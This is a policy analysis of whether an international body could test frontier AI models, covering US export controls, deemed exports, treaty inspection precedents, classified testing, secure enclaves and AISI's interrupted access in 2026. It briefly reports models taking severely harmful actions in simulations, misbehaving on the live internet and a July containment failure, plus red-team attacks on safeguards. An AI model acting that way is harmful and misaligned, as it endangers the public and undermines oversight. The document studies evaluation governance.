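In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the administration now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public may have a model. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved the open launch. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

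The White House says that participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Officials also presented the June directive as a response to one company's behaviour, and one of them blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

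The administration has a point legally, since no published rule requires a developer to apply for permission before a release. But Conner has the better case in practice, because a company that waits for approval for fear of a directive behaves much as it would under a licence. His argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive. He is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but in its statement OpenAI mentions only a request and its continuing work with the government.

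The threat was effective even though its legal basis was doubtful. Commerce regularly sends private letters telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed at once, because a court victory months later would have been of little use. No international body could act before settling whether it had the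 power to do so.

If Conner is right, CAISI's results since June 2026 are weaker evidence about an international body than its earlier results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI, and the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent were found after that. Their cooperation evidently did not depend on the order, but it may have depended on other powers the government still had, such as awarding contracts and imposing export controls.

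### Deemed exports and a staff of many nationalities

Under the American export regulations that BIS administers, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting them to Brazil. Releases to American citizens and permanent residents are not deemed exports.

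This would be awkward for an international body. If its testers came from 30 countries, a developer's lawyers might have to consider 30 destinations before admitting the team. The June directive would have made that review unnecessary, because it required a licence for every foreign person regardless of nationality.

Sending only American testers might not help either. The export control statute counts international organisations and foreign government agencies as foreign persons, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The body would therefore need permission even if none of its testers did, and its other members might reasonably wonder why only Americans could see American models. The same definition covers AISI, which had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. From 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it continue.

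Much depends on what counts as releasing a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who only sends prompts and reads the answers receives no controlled technology, because they never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The regulations exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that users can also reconstruct a model, by training a copy on enormous numbers of its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

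If the *Harvard Law Review* argument is right, an international body could do a good deal of testing remotely without any export. It would still have trouble with work that needs the weights, such as studying a model's internal workings, because access to the weights probably counts as a release. Keeping a copy of an American model in a secure laboratory in Geneva would be an ordinary export.

### The exception for inspectors

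American export law already accommodates some international inspectors. License Exception GOV lets companies send certain items to governments and international organisations without applying for individual licences. The full text is in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

For the IAEA, the exception covers equipment and software for official use in nuclear safeguards. It excludes the most sensitive items and all "technology", which in export law means technical information. The exception for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, is broader. It covers technology that foreign members of an inspection team learn by looking at American equipment or talking to staff at the site. Sharing technology in these ways would otherwise count as a deemed export,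 which is almost exactly the problem an AI testing team would face. The main limits are that the OPCW must keep business information confidential and that the exception does not cover samples collected in the United States.

Another part of GOV covers "cooperating governments", most of them American allies. An intergovernmental organisation can use it if all its members are cooperating governments. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not. A small group of allied states might therefore qualify under existing law, whereas a body that included China would need a new exception, even though China would be most likely to accept that body's findings.

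The inspectors' exceptions would not have helped in June, however. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited has its own list of exceptions. In a 2024 copy from BIS, that list omits the IAEA and OPCW provisions and includes only one part of GOV, for official use by the American government and for its programmes with foreign governments or international organisations. If the United States joined an AI body and Congress authorised the work, an American agency might be able to supply models under that part. Otherwise the body would have to apply for a licence.

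The United States can write an exception for international inspectors, but it wrote the OPCW's after agreeing to let those inspectors in. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. Officials can also move much faster. In a letter of 26 June, two weeks after the ban, Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the wording. Officials could add an international body to such a list within days, and could presumably remove it just as quickly.

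### From a treaty to a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, but not companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each member to pass laws that apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory. In the United States, a 1998 law and the regulations under it require chemical companies to declare certain activities and accept inspections. An international body without jurisdiction over companies can still inspect them if its members pass laws like these.

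Suppose an AI treaty worked similarly, and a body in Geneva wanted to test an unreleased model from a company in San Francisco. The body's governing council might have to approve the request, and the American delegate could object. If the council agreed, the request would go to an office in Washington, because the treaty would bind the United States. Officials there could reply that the treaty does not cover this model. They might also be able to refuse on security grounds, as the 1998 law lets the President do for a chemical inspection that could threaten national security. If they accepted the request, the Commerce Department would still have to license the export or find an exception that applied.

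The request would reach the company only after that. When a chemical company refuses a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, and an AI law could include the same step. The developer could fight the warrant in court while the planned release date passed. It could also consent but offer less useful access, such as a version of the model with every safeguard switched on. Officials could also object to the test records leaving the country, just as the OPCW exception does not cover samples.

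When AISI wanted to attack OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI was the main party that could block the request. A request under a treaty could be blocked at half a dozen points, most of them inside the government of the company's home country, but it has the advantage that the company's refusal need not be final. If the home country never joined the treaty, the international body would lose that advantage, although members could still forbid the sale of untested models in their own markets.

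The location of the body's headquarters would have a limited effect on its dependence on domestic law. A host-state agreement normally protects an organisation's buildings from the local police, exempts it from taxes and lets its staff and visitors enter the country, but it doesn't bind developers in other countries. If the headquarters were in Europe, each transfer of an American model to it would be an ordinary export, while in California, giving foreign staff access to the model would raise the problem of deemed exports. Host states also occasionally break their promises. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak.

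Immunities protect an international organisation from the courts and officials of its members. Under the UN's 1946 convention on immunities, no state may search the UN's archives, and nobody can sue its officials for their official acts. For an AI body, similar rules could stop a government from seizing test results it disliked or forcing a tester to reveal a rival company's secrets. AISI and CAISI have no such protection from their own governments. In the United States, though, an organisation generally qualifies for immunity only if the country participates in it and the President designates it. Even then, the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover all commercial activity.

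Developers may dislike these immunities. An American federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime, whereas an immune international official might face only dismissal. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff breach confidentiality, although the OPCW's head can waive the immunity of someone responsible for a serious leak. Members of the public have a similar worry. In July, one of AISI's tests attacked a real open-source project. If an international body had run that test, the victims might have had nobody to sue. Immunity protects a tester's independence but can raise c, and a new body would need strict confidentiality rules and probably an insurance fund to lower it.

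### What AISI achieved without compulsion

AISI had none of these treaty mechanisms, and some of its best access came from American companies that it could not compel to cooperate. For these companies, the benefits of expert testing seem to have outweighed the drawbacks, and British law seems to have had little to do with it.

The prospect of domestic law helped AISI slightly. Britain is a valuable market, and Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A developer might have hoped that working with AISI would make those rules milder or unnecessary. But the government has not yet made them law, and the companies kept cooperating. Fear of legislation should fade if the legislation never arrives, so the companies' willingness probably explains more of AISI's record than the threat does. The part of the record that depends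 on willingness should transfer fairly well to an international body if its testers are as good as AISI's and as careful with secrets.

A home country can also use domestic law to forbid its developers to share a model, even when they want to. AISI's early success made this easy to overlook, because AISI built most of its record while the US government was content for American companies to work with it. The June directive covered AISI along with every other foreign agency, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI for a time. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the voluntary framework was still secret in October, and it was unclear whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

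An international body might therefore manage, as AISI has, without the power to compel developers, but not without their home country's permission. An exception like the OPCW's, broad enough to cover the rule that Lutnick used, would give that permission in advance. Developers could still refuse to take part, but the US government would have to change a published rule before it could refuse on their behalf.

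## Can an international body do work that needs state secrets?

Testers who are allowed to receive a model must also be able to judge its answers. An ordinary chemist may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on making a chemical weapon would work. Many of the people who can tell gained that knowledge in government weapons or defence programmes, and they are not allowed to discuss it with anyone who lacks a clearance.

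Testing an AI model can involve secrets at several points. Testers need to know which step attackers usually fail at, so that they can ask about that step rather than about textbook material. Their list of questions is then sensitive, because anyone who read it would learn what is worth finding out, and the marking scheme is sensitive too. The model's answers may also be secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, so a correct design produced by a chatbot would arguably be classified.

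Testers need state secrets for some subjects more than others. They can often see whether a hacking attack works by running it against a simulated network, but nobody can check a bomb design that way. In chemistry and biology, published science covers much of what testers need, though some of the most useful details may be secret.

The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Taken literally, this would rule out an international body, but international organisations have handled military secrets for decades. Their experience is a better guide here than the AI institutes' short record.

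### Classified testing in Washington and London

In November 2024, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together and run joint exercises in which they attack models. The Energy Department is especially important for nuclear questions because its laboratories design American nuclear weapons.

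NIST reports that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and that developers frequently give it models with reduced safeguards or none. Anthropic has described similar work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal. The agency's specialists questioned Claude in a classified setting, then wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with the company. Anthropic's engineers used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, without seeing the secrets behind it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter was right about 96% of the time in early tests.

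Secrecy also makes results harder to check. The hacking tests in Trump's June order are classified, although testers probably need secrets less for hacking than for any other subject. Under the order, published in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". When the White House finalised the tests in August, an official did not immediately explain what they would measure or how agencies would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

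According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role, wrote to Cairncross asking him to let publication resume. Budd pointed out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

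Mingyan Liu objects more generally, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This might work well inside the United States, but it would do little for a foreign government, which would still have to trust one group of Americans to check another.

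In Britain, AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the work with Dstl in February 2025. According to his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, it is meant to assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge that could serve either medicine or weapons. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes its hacking research at length, including a set of more than 80 automated tests, but deliberately gives no details of its work on dual-use science.

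Only some posts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) require security vetting. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The standard clearance for secret material usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, although one AISI job advertisement specifies five. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive posts, usually requires ten. It includes a review of the candidate's finances and interviews with people who know them well, and it can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government.

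AISI can therefore give a newly arrived Brazilian researcher unclassified problems while cleared colleagues handle the secret ones. An international body could divide its staff the same way, but it would have no vetting service of its own, and few of its employees would have lived in its host country for ten years.

### NATO's shared clearances

NATO deals with this problem by leaving the vetting to its members. If a Portuguese official takes a job at its headquarters in Brussels, Portugal vets the official under rules that all members have accepted, then confirms the clearance to NATO. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* includes a standard form for this. Companies also apply through their own governments. A British firm working for a NATO agency asks Britain's vetting office to clear its employees, using a template letter from the Ministry of Defence (2014).

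A clearance does not entitle its holder to see everything at that level. An American, for example, must also need the information for a particular job and attend a briefing on how to handle it, according to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*. NATO needs approval from the government or office that produced the information before giving it to outsiders. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* binds both the member states and NATO's own staff.

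The alliance has worked for decades even though its members still keep many secrets from one another. Under an agreement on atomic information, the United States tells its allies what they need to know to plan for nuclear war and defend against nuclear attack. It shares nothing about military reactors or the nuclear propulsion of ships, and American officials decide what else the alliance needs to know, according to the text in the Dutch treaty series, *Tractatenblad* (2020).

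The arrangement depends on every member's vetting. Herman Simm ran the security department of Estonia's defence ministry and was responsible for protecting NATO secrets there, and he was also a Russian spy. An Estonian court convicted him of treason in 2009. If each of n members has a probability p of leaking a secret in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

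1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two members, 10% with ten and 26% with thirty. The real risks are neither equal nor independent, but an international body that shared its most dangerous test questions with every member would still face a higher risk of a leak as it added members.

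A group of allies could copy NATO's system for sharing secrets and use it for AI testing. That system could not work in a body that included both China and the United States, because each government would have to share secrets with the other's officials and accept the other's word that they could be trusted.

### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

Almost every country belongs to the OPCW, including the United States, China and Russia. Its inspectors have no common security clearance. Governments can label information they give the OPCW as confidential, and the OPCW then protects it at one of three levels. Staff see it only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A commission of members' representatives can consider disputes over leaks.

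These rules protect what the OPCW already holds. "Managed access" limits what inspectors learn in the first place. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the fullest version for challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of breaking the treaty. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the inspectors enter a building, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
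2. If there are too many sensitive buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of them at random.
3. When the inspectors take a sample, the host may insist that they test only for chemicals relevant to the treaty. The OPCW can run its instruments in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of such chemicals and keeps the rest of the results hidden.
4. If the host still refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

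No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well one would work with a government that had something to hide. But the OPCW has inspected thousands of industrial sites under its confidentiality rules, and chemical companies have continued to tolerate the inspections.

An AI developer could use similar measures to hide a model's design and training data while letting testers question it. This would address the developer's worry about trade secrets, but it wouldn't give the testers the secret knowledge they need. The OPCW mostly avoids that problem because the convention's lists of chemicals are public, and knowing that inspectors are looking for sarin doesn't teach anyone how to make it. But a list of the model answers that would most help someone build a biological weapon would help someone build one.

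### Intelligence from member states

Governments give intelligence to the IAEA, which has no spies of its own. The agency's staff compare it with their own measurements, inspection reports and public sources. If the intelligence seems credible, they can ask the accused government to explain it or ask to visit a site.

Sharing intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked well technically in the case of North Korea. In 1992 the agency's own analysis of samples suggested that the country had produced plutonium more times than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste, and the IAEA showed them to its governing board in February 1993. The photographs were more persuasive because the agency already had its own evidence. But North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the two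 sites and accused the IAEA of serving the United States.

Independent checks can also expose bad intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff soon found crude mistakes, such as the signature of a minister who had left office years before the letter's date. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's head told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

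Iran was a harder case. More than ten governments gave the IAEA information about Iran's suspected work on nuclear weapons, and the agency judged it credible overall. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not see the originals. Some of the governments had not let the agency hand over copies. The restriction may have protected their sources, but it kept Iran from examining some of the evidence and gave other states a reason to doubt the accusation.

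An AI body could use tips from governments in much the same way. If the NSA told it that a released model could break into a type of industrial control system, the body's testers could try the attack on a copy of that system without needing to know how the NSA found out. A tip that a model had given a correct answer about bomb design would be less useful, because the testers could repeat the question but couldn't tell whether the answer was correct.

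### The information barrier

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries were dismantling nuclear warheads and wanted to show that they would not reuse the plutonium in weapons. The IAEA could have confirmed this by measuring the plutonium parts, but this would have revealed secrets about how the weapons worked. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments must not help countries without nuclear weapons build them, and many of the IAEA's inspectors came from those countries.

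The solution was an information barrier, in which a machine processes the secret measurement and shows the inspectors only a conclusion about it. The host would place a sealed container between radiation detectors. A computer in a shielded box would calculate whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. Coloured lights would show whether the contents had passed. The machine would store none of the data, and it would lose power if anyone opened the box.

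The host feared that the machine might record a secret, and the inspectors feared that it was built to show a green light whatever was inside. The engineers called the host's checks certification and the inspectors' checks authentication. The inspectors could study the design and test the machine on harmless samples of known composition. They could also pick one of several identical machines at random for the inspection and take another apart. But once the chosen machine had measured a real weapon part, the host would be very reluctant to let them examine it again.

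Even green and red lights can reveal a secret if inspectors can ask enough questions. If an inspector could choose a new minimum mass before each of ten measurements, each answer could halve the range the mass might fall in, and all ten could narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range. Agreeing on one minimum in advance prevents this. A classified AI test would need a similar limit, because a developer who could submit hundreds of versions of a model and see which passed would learn a lot about the questions.

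Scientists from the two countries built working prototypes, but the governments declared the initiative's task complete in 2002 and never used the system to place weapons material under IAEA inspection. The initiative is good evidence that rivals can design such a system together, but it doesn't show that they would rely on one.

AI researchers have recently built something similar with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. In a 2024 pilot, staff from AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit, tried to test a model without either side revealing its material to the other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the steps in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. A researcher first wrote the test using fake versions of the model and questions, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The real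 model and questions then went into the enclave by an encrypted route, the test ran, and only the researcher received the results. The enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

The pilot used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows of public biology data as stand-ins for the secret material. It took about 28 minutes. Computation took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

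Singapore's institute has since used the method on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on tests whose data, model or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

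Enclaves are an improvement for an international body, because it could keep its questions secret from the developer while the developer protected its model. But someone who knows the secrets must still write the questions and decide what counts as a dangerous answer. Authentication is also a problem again, because the pilot relied on NVIDIA chips and on NVIDIA and Microsoft to confirm that the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues point out that someone else could confirm this, but everyone would have to trust them, and a Chinese official might not want to trust the security of an American chip.

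### What went wrong in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the main cautionary example of mixing inspections with intelligence. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid evidence from the start, so UNSCOM needed help from intelligence agencies. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Governments also lent it most of its inspectors and usually kept paying their salaries.

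Much of UNSCOM's work succeeded. It oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for years. With equipment and analysis from a few governments, it also began to intercept Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was moving material ahead of inspections.

In 1999, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden its own equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating.

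Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before these reports, so spying was not the only reason that UNSCOM failed. But the reports confirmed Iraq's accusations of spying and gave Russia and others on the Security Council a good reason to want UNSCOM gone. The Council replaced it in December 1999, and no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. The new commission's staff were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return, so that nobody could use his inspectors to collect it.

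An AI testing body would be at least as tempting to spies. Its staff might know about unreleased models, weaknesses in their safeguards and new ways of attacking software. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, other members would wonder whether the agency was also collecting targets if the body relied on it to judge AI models' dangerous hacking skills. Blix's rule would help, though it would be hard to enforce on seconded staff who planned to return to their old jobs.

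### Who would do the secret part?

National laboratories could run the secret part of a test and report only the result. The OPCW already does something like this. It sends important samples to at least two laboratories in a network of its members' own institutions, and the laboratories must keep passing regular proficiency tests. After the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The OPCW named the chemical only in a classified report to its members.

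For AI, a government laboratory such as Dstl could use its own secret questions to test a model and report whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. The laboratory would not have to share its secrets, and the international body would need few staff with security clearance. But members without such laboratories would have to accept a result they could not check. The laboratory's government might also want a particular answer, especially about a rival's model.

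The OPCW guards against errors by including control samples whose contents it already knows. An AI body could do the same by sending laboratories some models it had deliberately trained on dangerous material and others from which it had removed such material. This would test a laboratory's competence better than its honesty, because experts can often recognise a famous model from its answers and could lie about that one alone. Controls can also cause trouble, as in the Salisbury case, when Russia announced that a laboratory had found a different chemical and the OPCW had to explain that it came from a control sample.

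The international body could also include a small group of people with security clearances. The IAEA did this when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Specialists from nuclear-armed states examined Libya's weapon designs on the agency's behalf, and the documents then went to the United States under the agency's seal. Such a group could discuss a surprising result with the developer and the body's other testers more easily than a distant laboratory could.

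But the body would then have two classes of staff, and those without clearances could not check the conclusions of those with them. Most of the cleared staff would come from a few powerful countries that had vetted them and could end their careers by withdrawing their clearances. This is also the arrangement most like UNSCOM's. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that by default the two institutes should not share access to unreleased models or pre-release test results with the international network of institutes, though they could still share them with particular allies. That advice is sensible for the institutes, but it leaves little for an international group of cleared testers to work on.

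The body could also avoid secrets by testing models on safer substitutes for dangerous tasks. It might ask a model to solve a laboratory problem that involves a harmless microbe but requires the same skills as work with a dangerous one. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions published in 2024, takes a similar approach. Its questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and its makers removed the most sensitive items. Every member can inspect such a test, run it and debate the results, whatever its nationality or clearance.

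A public test that stands in for a secret one may measure the wrong thing. A model could do well on harmless microbes and fail at the step that matters for a weapon, or the reverse. Public questions also tend to end up in training data, which makes models look more capable than they are. National laboratories could reduce the first problem by giving several models both tests and publishing only how closely the scores agreed. They would need to repeat this as models changed, so the international body would still depend on them, though not for every test.

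A body with wide membership would do best to rely on stand-ins for secret material, with national laboratories checking them from time to time. The stand-ins should cover most hacking tests and much of chemistry and biology, but not nuclear weapons, where the secrets matter most and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may see them. A body made up only of allies could go further and use NATO's rules to give a group of its own security clearance.

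Rival states might believe warnings from a body that depended on one country's secrets if it could demonstrate the danger. Chinese and American engineers who watched a model break into a simulated power station would not need to trust the body much. Convincing rival states that a model is safe would be harder. If an American laboratory reported that an American model had passed a secret test, a Chinese official could not tell whether the model was safe, the test was easy or the report was false. Budd's letter would not reassure that official, since Budd valued CAISI's work partly for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones.

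The Trilateral Initiative avoided this problem because Russia and the United States each had secrets to protect, and neither needed the other's secrets to interpret a green light. Something similar may be possible for open-weight models, because no government needs a developer's permission to test them. American and Chinese weapons laboratories could each test the same model with their own secret nuclear questions and exchange only their conclusions. If both found that it gave serious help, other countries would have good reason to believe them. If they disagreed, the international body could ask each to test again, but it could not find out which was right unless one revealed its questions.

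## Does access to new models depend on being in the developers' home country?

The June directive showed that the US government could stop American developers from sharing models abroad. AISI's experience before and after the directive is a useful guide to what an international body could expect, because AISI is both an insider and an outsider. Some of its staff have clearances, and Britain's intelligence agencies work very closely with America's, but to OpenAI and Anthropic it is a foreign agency, as an international body would be.

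Being foreign did not at first limit AISI's access to new models. In June 2024, Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI shared its results with the American institute (now CAISI), which did not sign its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI until August. By May 2026, AISI was testing successive versions of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The tests used "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One version completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). In July, Anthropic included AISI's cyber range results in its safety documentation for another model, Claude Opus 5.

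### The interruption of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released a new model as Fable 5.1 for the public and as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the model to AISI before release, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. It did not explain why it had left AISI out (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency*, 2026). The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

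On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was because "they're American companies" and described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. According to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them.

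Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days before Politico's story, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these models too, though neither company confirmed that AISI had missed them.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind and would again let American developers give AISI early access (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

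Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, counting from Politico's story to *The Telegraph*'s. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reported reversal.

The White House may not have caused the first part of this gap. Butcher presents Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. Officials may have asked privately in August, which would fit Anthropic's remark about working with the government to add partners. The official's description of a standing policy fits less well, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September. eWeek pointed out that AISI had also tested Mythos 5 while it was restricted to selected American organisations. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with those two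 models.

The White House's request is a more likely cause than AISI's containment failure in July, after which Anthropic paused some external hacking tests. That pause would not explain why AISI also missed the chance to test the model's biological safeguards, and Anthropic did not stop all outside work on hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. The July incident may still have made Anthropic more willing to accept the White House's request.

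### What AISI missed

A tester who sees a model before release can still influence what the developer releases. In earlier work with Anthropic, government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with unpublished configurations and data about the filters that block dangerous requests. A tester can also report a flaw after launch, but customers are already using the product by then.

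Mythos 5.1 was also an important model to miss. Anthropic found that it was better at hacking than any of the company's earlier releases. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic put the model in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking but wrote that it was getting closer to the higher one, and an outside opinion is most valuable when a developer's own judgement is that close.

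Anthropic also reported that, in simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI was unusually well placed to check this claim because it had seen Mythos 5 misbehave on the live internet, but it could not do so before the launch.

AISI could still study Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, but only as any customer could. It could not switch the safeguards off to see what the underlying model would do. AISI's staff also continued to investigate what had gone wrong in July, because they already had the older model they needed for that work.

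### Access in other countries

The table gives one example of access for each of several public bodies. Developers and institutes often keep their arrangements private, so a body may have had more access than its example shows.

| Body | Example of access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Unreleased models from several developers | Voluntary agreements, the first of them signed in August 2024 |
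| AISI (Britain) | Unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Memoranda that do not bind the companies legally |
| ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) | Mythos 5, three months after its launch | Permission to use a restricted model |
| Singapore's institute | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model | A project with Google and OpenMined |
| Institutes in Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | Released models | Joint tests through the Network |

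Anthropic also signed a memorandum with Japan's institute in October 2025, mainly about evaluation methods. India set up its institute as a network of universities and other partners, which is better suited to research than to guarding a secret model.
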